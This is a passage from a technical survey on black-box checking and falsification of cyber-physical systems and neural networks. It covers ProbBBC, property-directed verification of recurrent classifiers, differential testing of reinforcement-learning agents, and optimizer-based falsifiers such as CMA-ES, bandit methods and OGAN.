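With N = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.019, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.281 to 0.319. The prediction of 0.36 is well outside it. This bound is cautious because it holds for any true probability; the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.013. ProbBBC uses a t-test, a standard test of whether a gap is too large to be due to chance, and this test would also reject the prediction.

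ProbBBC then looks for the part of the hypothesis that is wrong. It checks the beginnings of the recorded runs, shortest first, and compares the frequency of each output with its predicted probability. Suppose the car first drifted left in 2,500 of the runs, and the strategy's next input was a right bend. If the car then left the lane in 410 of these runs, the frequency is 16.4% instead of the predicted 20%, and with 2,500 runs the difference is too large to be due to chance. ProbBBC returns this beginning to the learner as a counterexample.

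If the runs do not contradict the prediction, or if no single prefix explains the difference between the two, ProbBBC compares the system and the hypothesis on random words. It stops the 5,000 runs early and returns to learning if one run is impossible in the hypothesis or if new data makes the table inconsistent.

Halving ε takes four times as many runs. Aichernig and Tappler evaluate their final strategies with ε and δ both at 0.01, which requires 26,492 runs. At 30 seconds per simulator run, that would take more than nine days, and 5,000 runs would take nearly 42 hours.

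### How close the strategies came to the optimum

Shijubo and colleagues compared the two methods on six systems whose MDPs they knew, so PRISM could compute the true maximum. None of the systems contains a neural network. One is a slot machine on which the player tries to get three bars. Two are servers with random crashes added, one for MQTT (a messaging protocol for small devices) and one for the internet protocol TCP. Two are grids where a robot sometimes slips to a neighbouring square, and in the last system two processes toss coins until they agree. Only the servers are testing problems in the narrow sense. In the other systems the strategy acts as a controller that tries to reach a goal, but the calculation is the same.

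The table shows the longest deadline for each system, with averages over 20 repetitions. Shijubo and colleagues estimated each strategy's success rate from 5,000 runs, so an average can slightly exceed the true maximum.

| System | States | Steps run on the system | True maximum | ProbBBC | ProbBlackReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 471 | 15 million | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| Slot machine, only the bars visible | 471 | 7 million | 0.510 | 0.509 | 0.448 |
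| MQTT server | 62 | 3 million | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.815 |
| TCP server | 156 | 1.2 million | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| Small grid | 35 | 4 million | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.569 |
| Large grid | 72 | 1.5 million | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.068 |
| Coin-tossing processes | 272 | 4 million | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.218 |

Across all 24 formulas, including those with shorter deadlines, ProbBBC's average was within 1.5% of the true maximum. Single repetitions could be worse. The worst one for the slot machine with a medium deadline reached 0.453, when the maximum was 0.499. ProbBlackReach's average fell more than 2.5% short of the maximum on half of the formulas. On the two servers, though, it stayed within 0.5% at every deadline, and it often found a decent strategy sooner than ProbBBC.

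Aichernig and Tappler's experiments used between 6,000 runs (for the MQTT server) and 100,000 (for the slot machine). They counted a strategy as near-optimal if its estimated success rate was within 0.01 of the maximum. In most experiments the median repetition produced a near-optimal strategy, but with the coin-tossing processes and the longer deadline, only somewhat more than a quarter of the repetitions did. Random testing crashed the TCP server in fewer than 1% of runs at every deadline, while the best learned strategies crashed it in 19% to 77%.

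Without the 5,000-run check, ProbBBC can find mistakes in the hypothesis only by trying random words, and its average on the TCP server dropped from 0.768 to 0.019. On the MQTT server, removing the check made almost no difference. Anything from 2,500 to 10,000 runs per check gave similar results.

Hiding part of the slot machine's display made ProbBBC's task easier. When the machine showed only which reels had a bar, many states that behaved alike also looked alike, and the learned models shrank from about 160 states to about 50. A tester designing a mapper for a car can similarly leave out distinctions that don't affect what happens next.

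It would be hard to run this many steps on a real car. At one second per step, 1.2 million steps take two weeks and 15 million take almost six months. Computing time also grows quickly with the number of states. On random grids with 196 states, ProbBBC needed around 3.5 hours to come close to the optimum. The time grew roughly as the number of states to the power 3.38, so doubling the states multiplies it by about ten. If this trend held up to about 1,900 states, the size of Waga's largest automata for the transmission model, an MDP of that size would take about nine months.

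### Why the result is only a lower estimate

Shijubo and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, ProbBBC's hypotheses converge to a model equivalent to the system, and its strategies therefore converge to the best one. The proof requires that the system be an MDP with finitely many states and be "deterministic" in the sense above. It also requires that, if the search never ends, the random words explore infinitely often every path that repeats no state. The main step is to show that the strategy checks can't go on forever, so ProbBBC always goes on to test random words.

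A noisy car is unlikely to meet these conditions. Its speeds and positions are continuous, and noise may take it to 112 or 114 km/h. The mapper reports both as "below 120", so the outputs no longer reveal which state the car is in. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem applies only in the limit and doesn't bound the error after, say, a million steps. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), a research agenda from the same year still lists such bounds for learned quantitative models as an open challenge.

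A finite search provides a strategy and an estimate of its success rate. The worst case is at least as bad as any strategy the tester has found. In the lane example, the interval from 0.281 to 0.319 refutes, with 95% confidence, a requirement that the car leave its lane in at most 25% of such drives on any road. It can't establish a requirement of at most 35%, because a strategy that nobody has found might reach 0.5. On the large grid, some repetitions of ProbBlackReach ended with a success rate of 0, although 0.671 was possible. If the search had been for crashes, a tester would have wrongly concluded from those repetitions that the system was very safe.

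(Even the lower estimate needs some care. A tester who evaluates a hundred strategies and reports the highest estimate will tend to report too much, since luck helped to pick the winner. Running the winner again on fresh runs removes this bias.)

An upper bound requires more knowledge of the system. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any chance of coming up, and 0 if it has none. A tester who has seen only tails cannot tell these cases apart, however many tosses there have been. With no deadline, the tester therefore has to know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for every transition that exists. A deadline makes this less of a problem, because a very rare transition then adds very little to the probability.

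A tester who can also see the states can bound the maximum from both sides. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which gives every transition probability a confidence interval and then computes the best strategy for the most and the least favourable values. The intervals all have to hold at once, so they share the allowed error. With 100 transitions and a total error of 5%, each interval gets 0.05%. By the formula above, it then needs about 2.25 times as many samples as an interval with the full 5% would need for the same width.

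Kueffner and colleagues found a mistake in most existing work of this kind. The programs compute intervals, check whether the result is precise enough, and collect more samples if it isn't, but they use the full 5% error allowance at every check. This is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Kueffner and colleagues replace the intervals with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the tester checks them. Their tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

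## What has automata learning found in neural networks and learned agents?

Most of the neural networks that researchers have checked with automata learning are sequence classifiers rather than controllers. A sequence classifier reads a word letter by letter and then accepts or rejects it, for example as a normal or abnormal log of a computer system. Nearly all the confirmed violations come from such networks, and there is much less evidence on neural controllers that act in an environment.

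A classifier is far easier to query than a car. It resets before each word and always gives the same output for the same word. Its input alphabet is finite, so the tester needs no mapper. Its output also does not affect its next input, so there is no closed loop.

These classifiers are recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers from one letter to the next as memory. An automaton's state also changes with every letter, so automata are a natural model for them. However, the memory consists of real numbers, and a recurrent network can do things that no finite automaton can, such as matching brackets nested to any depth. L* might then add states forever, which is a good reason to check the requirement before the model is complete.

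### Black-box checking of a classifier

*Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) adapts black-box checking to recurrent networks. It expresses the requirement as a finite automaton that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. For example, a network might be meant to recognise valid XML, a text format with nested opening and closing tags. No finite automaton can describe valid XML completely, but one can express the weaker requirement that a closing tag eventually follows every opening tag.

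Property-directed verification uses the loop of black-box checking with a different equivalence test. The test tries random words, looking for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds none, the program reports that the requirement holds, with a statistical guarantee.

This test looks only for words that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If there are none, and the requirement allows every word that the hypothesis accepts, then the network meets the requirement. This holds even if the hypothesis also accepts some allowed words that the network rejects.

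To draw a random word, the program adds random letters and stops with a fixed probability after each one. It needs enough words to show, with confidence 1 − γ, that fewer than a fraction ε of such words reveal a difference. If n equivalence tests came before, this takes

(1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) · ln 2)

words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005, so the first test needs about 16,600 words and the eleventh about 30,500. The number grows because each test gets half the error allowance of the one before, so that the total never exceeds γ. This avoids the mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in programs for Markov decision processes.

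### Comparison with simpler methods

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this loop with simpler methods on 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They trained a recurrent network to imitate each automaton and kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on their training data. They then made 138 requirements by adding accepting states to the original automata. A violation is a word that the network accepts but the requirement, and so also the original automaton, rejects.

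One of the two simpler methods runs random words through the network and checks each answer against the requirement. The other extracts an automaton from the network, then model-checks the automaton. All three methods had ten minutes per requirement.

| Method | Requirements refuted | Average time (s) | Average queries | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words only | 122 | 92 | 286,063 | 111 |
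| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 | 28,318 | 11 |

Extracting an automaton before checking the property did badly because the automaton has to describe everything the network does, including its mistakes. The networks had learned from automata with at most 30 states, but the final extracted automata had 319 on average, compared with 26 for property-directed verification.

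Random testing found the most violations, so property-directed verification missed at least 13. Property-directed verification was more than four times as fast on average, but largely because of the 16 cases in which random testing found nothing. The random tester used a more demanding formula, which required it to test 16.6 million words before it could report that a property held. At its average speed that would take nearly an hour and a half, so these cases must have run to the ten-minute limit, and they account for about three quarters of its total time. In the other 122 cases it took about 25 seconds on average, hardly longer than property-directed verification. The clearer advantage of learning is that its counterexamples are a tenth as long as those from random testing.

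On a car simulator that takes 30 seconds per run, 28,318 queries would take almost ten days.

### From one wrong word to a pattern

A learned automaton can also show how a mistake generalises. One of the counterexamples was the word abcee. In the hypothesis, the letters abce formed a loop, which suggested that repeating them would not change the network's answer. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested words that repeated abce from 1 to 100 times and ended with another e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100. They then automated this check for loops along each counterexample, counting a loop as faulty if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions were violations. They found faulty loops for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. A random tester would have reported one long word in each case, without showing which part of it mattered.

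They also trained seven networks on records of who met whom in places such as hospitals and schools. The networks had to recognise chains of contacts along which a disease could spread. The requirement was that consecutive people in a chain must have met at some time. All three methods refuted it for all seven networks, whose accuracy on test data averaged 99%. Property-directed verification needed only two-state automata and 0.4 seconds on average, and each of its counterexamples was a pair of people who had never met. Random testing was about as fast, but one of its counterexamples was 71 people long. Extraction took about eleven minutes per network. (The valid chains in the training data contained 5 to 15 people, so the networks had little reason to handle pairs correctly.)

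Automata learning has also been used to check whether small changes to a word can change a network's answer. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this adversarial robustness, which is unrelated to the robustness of a signal. A 500-letter word over two letters can have exactly five letters changed in about 255 billion ways, too many to try. In one experiment, the network had to accept words of even length, so changing letters should never change its answer. Property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average for this and a similar language, compared with 24 seconds for testing random changes. Testing random changes was faster for words of fewer than 30 letters. No method found a violation in these networks, all of which had 100% accuracy, so the experiment compares only how long the methods take when they find no violation.

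### Which words to test

As with cars, much depends on the equivalence test. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, repeated the 138 checks with three ways of choosing words and a limit of five minutes:

| Source of the test words | Requirements refuted | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94 | 89 |
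| Words generated from the hypothesis | 109 | 38 |
| Words about which the network is least certain | 30 | 177 |

The last method resembles a search guided by robustness. A network of this kind gives each word a score and accepts the word if the score is above 0.5, so the search favours words that score close to 0.5. This method did much worse than choosing letters at random. Khmelnitsky and colleagues explain that the score doesn't guide the search towards words that might be mistakes.

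Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, also found that tests based on the structure of the hypothesis work best. They exposed errors in extracted automata that had been missed by both random sampling and a method with access to the network's internal values. His team won a competition in extracting models from networks with this approach.

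He also examined whether a tester could skip the queries and read the automaton's states directly from the network's memory. If the memory formed one cluster of similar values for each state, a clustering program could recover the states. With a reasonable number of clusters, clustering recovered the states perfectly in only 58% of cases for networks trained on finite automata. For networks trained on languages with nesting, the clusters hardly matched the true states.

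### Learning the set of violations

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) proposed a more direct method, which learns an automaton of the network's violations instead of the network itself. Suppose a network classifies sequences of clicks in a web shop and must reject any in which a customer buys with an empty cart. For each sequence that L* tries, the program runs the network and answers "yes" if the network accepts the sequence but the requirement forbids it, and "no" otherwise. L* then learns the set of sequences that the network wrongly accepts.

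If this automaton accepts any word, the network violates the requirement, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has returned "yes", and the queried word is a real violation. The method therefore needs no model checker and can't raise a false alarm. The requirement can be any program that accepts or rejects words, even another neural network. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes a random equivalence test, the result is a statistical guarantee like the one above. Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states to ensure that learning stops.

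In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) applied the method to several networks. The times are averages over five runs, and the ranges cover different settings of ε and the confidence level.

| What the network judges | Requirement | First violation (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of cruise-control software | Only brake after accelerating, and only once each time | none | 0.004–0.5 |
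| Clicks in a web shop | Don't buy with an empty cart | 0.7–3.9 | 103–191 |
| Clicks in a web shop | Don't press "buy" twice in a row | 37–81 | 148–428 |
| Logs of a file system | A log with an unfamiliar message type is abnormal | 1.3–5.6 | 456–555 |
| Human DNA sequences | Recognise a short pattern near the start of a gene | none | 5–868 |

The file-system network is the most convincing case, because nobody had planted the fault. Its training data contained only normal logs, in which 13 of the message types never occurred. On 33,600 test logs, the network never mistook an abnormal log for a normal one. Yet it accepted some logs with unfamiliar message types, and the learned automaton showed that this could happen when such a message was among the first two entries. A developer can use this result to decide where to look for the fault and what kind of training data to add.

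In the web shop, Mayr and colleagues had deliberately added faulty sequences to the training data. The automaton showed that the violation occurred whenever a customer had opened a session and requested the list of products. A developer can act on this condition, whereas a single counterexample would not show which of its clicks mattered. Some words the automaton accepts may not be violations, though, because L* generalises from the words it has tried.

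This extra information takes time. Extracting an automaton of the entire web-shop network took only 8 to 36 seconds on average, less than learning its violations. The direct method is faster when there is little or nothing to find. On the cruise-control network it finished in under a second, while extraction often hit its limit of 200 seconds. Five of the extracted automata violated the requirement, but the network rejected every counterexample. Mayr and colleagues then tried two million random sequences for each of the five and found no real violation. (Despite its name, this network controls no car. It only judges whether a sequence of actions is one that the software could produce.)

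Until the direct method has seen a violation, its hypothesis is an automaton that accepts nothing and so cannot guide the search. Apart from a few very short words, the search is then random testing. Black-box checking can do better because its hypothesis describes the network's behavior and may predict a violation that no run has yet shown. For a 99.6% accurate network trained on two kinds of nested brackets, at least three of five runs finished in time in each setting, but only one of them found a violation.

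The same method can learn where two networks disagree, because the requirement can be another network. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on a simple language and another on part of it. Both passed the check against the full language, but the automaton describing their disagreements was not empty. One difference was that the second network rejected the empty word.

### Vehicles in a platoon

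When automata learning is applied to a vehicle, the learner queries a whole closed loop. Karl Meinke applied learning-based testing to platoons, in which vehicles follow one another closely under automated control. According to *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (2019), he connected the platooning system to the learner as software and checked safety requirements with yes-or-no answers. The learned automaton described the whole platoon. Learning-based testing runs counterexamples from the automaton on the system under test, which here was the simulated platoon. The work provides evidence about automated driving but not about neural networks.

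*Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* also describes using such runs to train a model that predicts how a platoon behaves. The models had large errors whether the runs came from learning-based testing or random testing. These errors don't count against learning-based testing as a way to find violations, since runs chosen to find violations need not represent ordinary driving.

Muškardin raises the more serious difficulty that deterministic automata of platoons grow extremely large. For example, a mapper might report two vehicles as "close" whether they are 10.0 or 10.4 metres apart, even though the same braking manoeuvre leads to a collision only in the first case. A deterministic automaton needs separate states for the two distances, and then for many finer differences. A Markov decision process can use a single state in which braking leads to a collision with some probability.

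### Testing trained agents against each other

Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, use this idea to model the surroundings of a neural controller. Their method, CASTLE, starts with recorded runs of an agent, a controller trained by trial and reward. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Reduce the measurements to the few combinations that best predict which action the agent takes.
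2. Group similar situations into clusters, and use the number of each cluster as an output letter.
3. Learn a Markov decision process from the resulting sequences and refine it with new runs, as ProbBlackReach does, with the completed task as the goal to reach.

The first two steps replace the mapper that FalCAuN users must design by hand. A cluster can still become several states if situations within it have different futures.

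In this method the input letters are the agent's actions, so the automaton describes how the environment responds to them, not how the network chooses them. Tappler and colleagues tested it on four standard control tasks in simulation. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, strategies computed from the automaton earned at least as much reward as neural networks trained for the task, so the automaton must have captured most of what matters for landing.

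A later version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), uses the automaton to compare pairs of agents, which is called differential testing. The automaton's states represent the situations that the tests should cover. Both agents continue from the same position, and the tester counts how often each one fails. Muškardin did this for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, in Lunar Lander and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and found significant differences between the paired agents' failure rates.

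Comparing the agents removes the need to know in advance which positions are hopeless. If a spacecraft is falling too fast, no controller can save it, so a crash is not evidence of a fault in the agent. Muškardin therefore counts a test as valid only if at least one of the agents reaches a safe state. If one lands and the other crashes from the same position, the crash was avoidable. However, the tester misses faults that both agents share, because it discards every position from which both fail.

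These agents are real neural feedback controllers, and their failures occurred in the simulated environment, not just in a learned model. But the tasks are small, and the tests compare failure rates instead of searching for a violation of a temporal-logic requirement. Apart from the neural benchmarks in tool competitions, the evidence for black-box checking of neural networks therefore comes almost entirely from sequence classifiers. Khmelnitsky and colleagues did not study recurrent networks that act in an environment, leaving them to future work.

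### Other methods in recent work

Much of the recent work on these systems uses other methods. In 2025, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti presented a way to verify agents with memory, including recurrent networks, together with their environment. It handles all of LTL, including requirements with no time limit, by translating the problem into constraints for a solver. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Lin and Hong prove that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. They calculate bounds on the network's internal values and split the ranges where the bounds are too loose. Their method requires access to the network's weights, and it again concerns classifiers, here of images and pen strokes.

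*Learning from the Test* (2026) also presents a black-box testing tool for trained agents. The tool, Delta, searches for crashes and for cases in which an agent performs worse than it should. Like the basic loop of black-box checking, it assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic. However, it searches for crashes with an existing fuzzer, a program that generates many varied test cases, instead of a learned automaton.

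## How do falsifiers that do not learn automata work?

Most falsifiers build no automaton. They describe the input signal by a few numbers and let a numerical optimizer look for the numbers that give the lowest robustness. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, write the usual procedure as a short loop:

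1. The optimizer proposes a value for each control point, which fixes an input signal.
2. The tester runs the system on that signal and computes the robustness of the output.
3. If the robustness is negative, the search has found a violation and stops. Otherwise the optimizer receives the result and proposes new values, until the budget of simulations runs out.

The optimizer uses only the proposed numbers and their robustness, so the tester needs no access to the system beyond running it and no input alphabet.

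The tester still has to decide how many control points to use and how to fill the gaps between them. More points allow more varied signals but give the optimizer more numbers to search over. These choices can have a large effect even without an optimizer. In the 2026 competition report by Khandait and colleagues, when participants could choose their own signal format, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in only one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. With a fixed format, in which signals stay constant for at least five seconds at a time, it succeeded in all ten attempts, after 20.5 simulations on average. For the second-gear requirement, however, the fixed format raised the average from 4.1 simulations to 74.1.

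### Three control points and six runs

Suppose a tester sets a car's throttle at seconds 0, 10 and 20, and each value holds for ten seconds. The car starts at rest. Its speed at the end of each period is half its speed at the start of the period plus 0.7 times the throttle, and it changes steadily in between. The requirement is that the speed stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. A very simple optimizer changes some of the values at random and keeps the change if the robustness falls:

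| Run | Throttle | Speed at 10, 20 and 30 s | Robustness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 60, 50 | 28, 56, 63 | 57 | start here |
| 2 | 40, 60, 90 | 28, 56, 91 | 29 | keep |
| 3 | 80, 30, 90 | 56, 49, 87.5 | 32.5 | go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 60, 90, 90 | 42, 84, 105 | 15 | keep |
| 5 | 60, 100, 100 | 42, 91, 115.5 | 4.5 | keep |
| 6 | 90, 100, 100 | 63, 101.5, 120.75 | −0.75 | violation |

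A real search would waste more runs than this one. Still, only about one in 16,500 possible inputs violates the requirement, so random sampling would need about 16,500 runs on average. (Trying only the extreme values, 0 and 100, would take at most eight. Coarse input alphabets benefit from the same shortcut on speed limits.)

### What the optimizer keeps between runs

Two widely used toolboxes, Breach from 2010 and S-TaLiRo from 2011, supply the simulation, the robustness calculation and a choice of optimizers. Simulated annealing, a traditional choice in S-TaLiRo, differs from the search above in that it sometimes accepts a worse input. If the robustness rises by Δ, it accepts the new input with probability

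e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Run 3 was worse than run 2 by 3.5. At a temperature of 5, simulated annealing would accept it about half the time, and at a temperature of 1 only 3% of the time. Early in the search it can therefore climb out of a local minimum, and later it settles down. Between runs it needs only the current input, its robustness and the temperature. It makes no use of the hundreds of other runs it may have paid for.

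CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the inputs. It draws a group of inputs from the distribution, ranks them by robustness, and moves the centre towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have led to improvements. In the example, the last throttle value affects the final speed four times as much as the first, and stretching lets the search exploit such differences without having them specified in advance. For ten control points, CMA-ES stores a centre of ten numbers, a step size, and a table of 55 numbers that describe the distribution's shape.

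Breach offers several optimization methods, including CMA-ES, simulated annealing and global Nelder–Mead. In the experience of Zhang and colleagues, CMA-ES did best of these. Their own program keeps about ten inputs and moves each one three times before picking the best, so one step of the loop above can take about thirty simulations.

Bayesian optimization is meant for simulations that are too slow to run many times. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all previous runs. The model predicts the robustness of any untested input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. One common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction and runs the input with the lowest result. If one input has a predicted robustness of 8 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 20 with an uncertainty of 12, the results are 6 and −4. The rule picks the second input because the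 robustness in that region is poorly known and the region might contain a violation. Fitting the model adds computing time between simulations. With the standard calculation, doubling the number of runs makes fitting take about eight times as long.

Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, has a variant that searches for violations of several requirements together. It runs 100 samples first, then chooses inputs one at a time. When it refutes a requirement, it continues with the rest, so all ten requirements for the automatic transmission share one budget of 1,500 simulations.

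### When one unit drowns out another

All these optimizers depend on the robustness value, which can be misleading when a requirement combines two signals. Zhang and colleagues use the requirement that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must be faster than 20 km/h. At each moment the robustness is

max(4000 − engine speed, car speed − 20).

If the engine turns at 3,000 rpm and the car drives at 60 km/h, the two margins are 1,000 and 40, and the maximum is 1,000. Slowing the car to 25 km/h brings it much closer to violating the speed half of the condition, but the maximum stays at 1,000, so the optimizer gets no information about the car's speed until the engine margin has shrunk to a few dozen. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make this problem worse by turning the 1,000 into 60,000.

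This is the scale problem, and replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve it, since the larger numbers still dominate. CMA-ES doesn't solve it either, because the maximum hides one of the signals before CMA-ES ranks the runs. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the robustness values, so multiplying all of them by 60 would have no effect on it.

Zhang and colleagues' program avoids comparing the two margins by working on one part of the requirement at a time. It treats the choice between the parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the best one so far.

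The simpler case is a requirement with "and", such as "the car is slower than 135 and the engine slower than 4,780 rpm". Violating either half is enough. The program minimises the robustness of one half for a step, then decides which half to work on next. Its reward for working on a half is the "hill-climbing gain":

(highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far.

If the speed margin has fallen from 60 to 45, the gain is 0.25. If the engine margin has fallen from 2,000 to 800, the gain is 0.6, and it would also be 0.6 in revolutions per hour, because the unit cancels out. One of the two bandit rules they try, UCB1, then picks the half with the highest value of

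R + c · √(2 ln(k − 1) / N),

where R is the average reward for that half, k is the number of the current attempt, N counts the earlier attempts on that half, and c is a constant. The second term grows for a half that the program has neglected, so it will occasionally return to the one that looks worse.

A requirement with "or" is harder, because both halves have to fail at the same moment. When the program works on one half, it computes the robustness only over the moments at which the other half has already failed. In the first example, it would look for the lowest car speed among the moments when the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. Negative robustness at any of those moments means that the whole requirement is violated. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, the program has nothing to minimise, so the method assumes that each half is easy to violate alone. Zhang and colleagues consider this case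 the more important one, since most industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, the system must do that", which is equivalent to "either this does not happen, or the system does that". When they multiplied one signal by factors of up to 1,000, their search performed almost the same.

ForeSee extends the idea to nested formulas. It represents the formula as a tree, uses a tree search to choose which parts to measure numerically and which to treat as true or false, and runs CMA-ES on the chosen parts. FalCAuN's model checker avoids the scale problem because it works with true and false predicates, but its robustness-guided equivalence tests still have the problem.

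Requirements about gears cause a different problem, the flat scores described earlier. ATheNA lets an engineer add a hand-written score to the automatic one. For the requirement about first gear, its team gave the automatic score no weight and rewarded inputs whose first three throttle values were close to 35%, 0% and 50%. The team got these numbers by reverse-engineering the model, which a tester couldn't do with a true black box.

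### Searching a copy of the system

If one simulation takes hours, even a good optimizer runs out of time. ARIsTEO therefore fits a fast approximation to a few runs of the system and searches the approximation instead. In the competition, it started from a single run and predicted each output as a weighted sum of the last two outputs and two earlier inputs. It then used S-TaLiRo to search the approximation for an input that violated the requirement, and ran that input on the real model. If the real model did not violate the requirement, ARIsTEO added the new run to its data and refitted the approximation.

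Black-box checking has the same structure, but it uses an automaton instead of the fitted formula and a model checker instead of the optimizer. When the search finds nothing, a model checker can show that the hypothesis contains no violation, whereas an optimizer may have missed one in the approximation. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) reports a trial on two versions of an industrial model with three requirements. ARIsTEO found violations in every case, taking four hours on average, while S-TaLiRo found none within four hours.

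FReaK, which Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) presented in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, searches its approximation far more thoroughly. It relies on a way of making nonlinear dynamics linear by adding variables. For example, if a system replaces x with 0.9x and y with 0.5y + x² at every step, the x² term makes it nonlinear. If we add a third variable z = x², then z becomes 0.81z and y becomes 0.5y + z at every step, so all three rules are linear. Such a description is called a Koopman model. For most real systems, no short list of extra variables makes the model exact, so FReaK fits an approximate one to the data.

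For a linear model, a program can compute the set of all states that any allowed input can reach. FReaK combines this set with the STL formula and solves for the trajectory with the lowest robustness. It then runs the corresponding input on the real system. If the system doesn't violate the requirement, FReaK uses the run to improve the model for the next round.

The formula is the main reason the problem is slow to solve. Each "or" and each "eventually" makes the solver choose which part or moment counts, and 30 yes-or-no choices already give more than a billion combinations. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) replaces these choices with weights, which leaves a much easier linear problem. Long requirements with nested time windows remain difficult because the solver has to consider so many moments.

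Other tools differ in what they approximate. FlexiFal's neural-network version predicts the system's outputs. The newer version, in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a decision tree to predict the robustness directly. Each leaf corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "throttle above 80 at second 10 and brake below 20". The program picks a leaf with negative predicted robustness, or the lowest if none is negative, and simulates inputs that meet its conditions. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) instead trains a neural network to act as the system's differential equation. Since the network is differentiable, the search can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output.

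### Learning to produce inputs

A program can also learn to generate dangerous inputs. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2023) presents OGAN, which trains two networks during the search. One learns from the completed runs to predict robustness. The other, a generative network, learns to turn random numbers into inputs for which the first predicts low robustness. The tester runs a promising input, adds the result to the data and trains both networks again. OGAN needs no earlier model of the system. A related algorithm, WOGAN, uses a different type of generative network and was first used to generate roads on which a car's lane-keeping system fails.

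Reinforcement learning can adjust the input during the run, whereas OGAN and the optimizers fix the entire input beforehand. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that reads the system's current output, chooses the next piece of the input, and receives a reward based on robustness. The simulator must therefore be able to pause and return its outputs partway through the run.

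Choosing the reward is difficult. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and drives at 100, 112, 90 and then 105. The lowest margin so far is 20, then 8, 8 and 8. An agent that receives only this number gets no signal that speeding up from 90 to 105 was useful. CRLFal, a 2026 tool, instead calculates at each step how much the current behavior contributes to a violation. One of its networks picks the next input, while another estimates how much reward that choice will bring over the rest of the run.

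### Using the network's insides

A tester who can see inside the neural controller can learn more from a single run than its robustness value. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) uses gradients to search for violations in a closed loop. A gradient shows how much a small change in each input value would change the robustness. In the three-point example, one more unit of throttle lowers the robustness by 0.175 in the first period, 0.35 in the second and 0.7 in the third, as long as the speed peaks at the end. An optimizer without gradients would need three extra runs to measure these effects, or ten for ten control points.

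The gradient must account for the car's response as well as the network. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence (2019)* describes a gray-box method that also uses linear approximations of the model along each run, which tools for Simulink can supply. A gradient leads only to the nearest minimum, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine gradients with random search. This combination did better than simulated annealing in their experiments.

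FalsifAI records which of the network's neurons become active and when, and alternates between looking for inputs that produce new patterns of activity and inputs that lower the robustness. When a pattern is new, the controller may behave in ways that earlier runs haven't shown. That behavior isn't necessarily dangerous, so the search also has to look for inputs that lower the robustness.

A tester who can separate the network from the rest of the system can first find the situations where the network's errors affect safety, and then look for errors only there. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, test an emergency braking system that uses a deep network to recognise obstacles. Their falsifier first examines the system with a recogniser that is always right and with one that is always wrong. The network's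 answer doesn't matter in situations where the car stops in time with both, and a better network wouldn't help where it crashes with both. In the remaining situations, the car is safe only if the recogniser is right, so a second program searches these for images that the network misclassifies. The tester therefore doesn't have to search all possible images, most of which have no bearing on safety.

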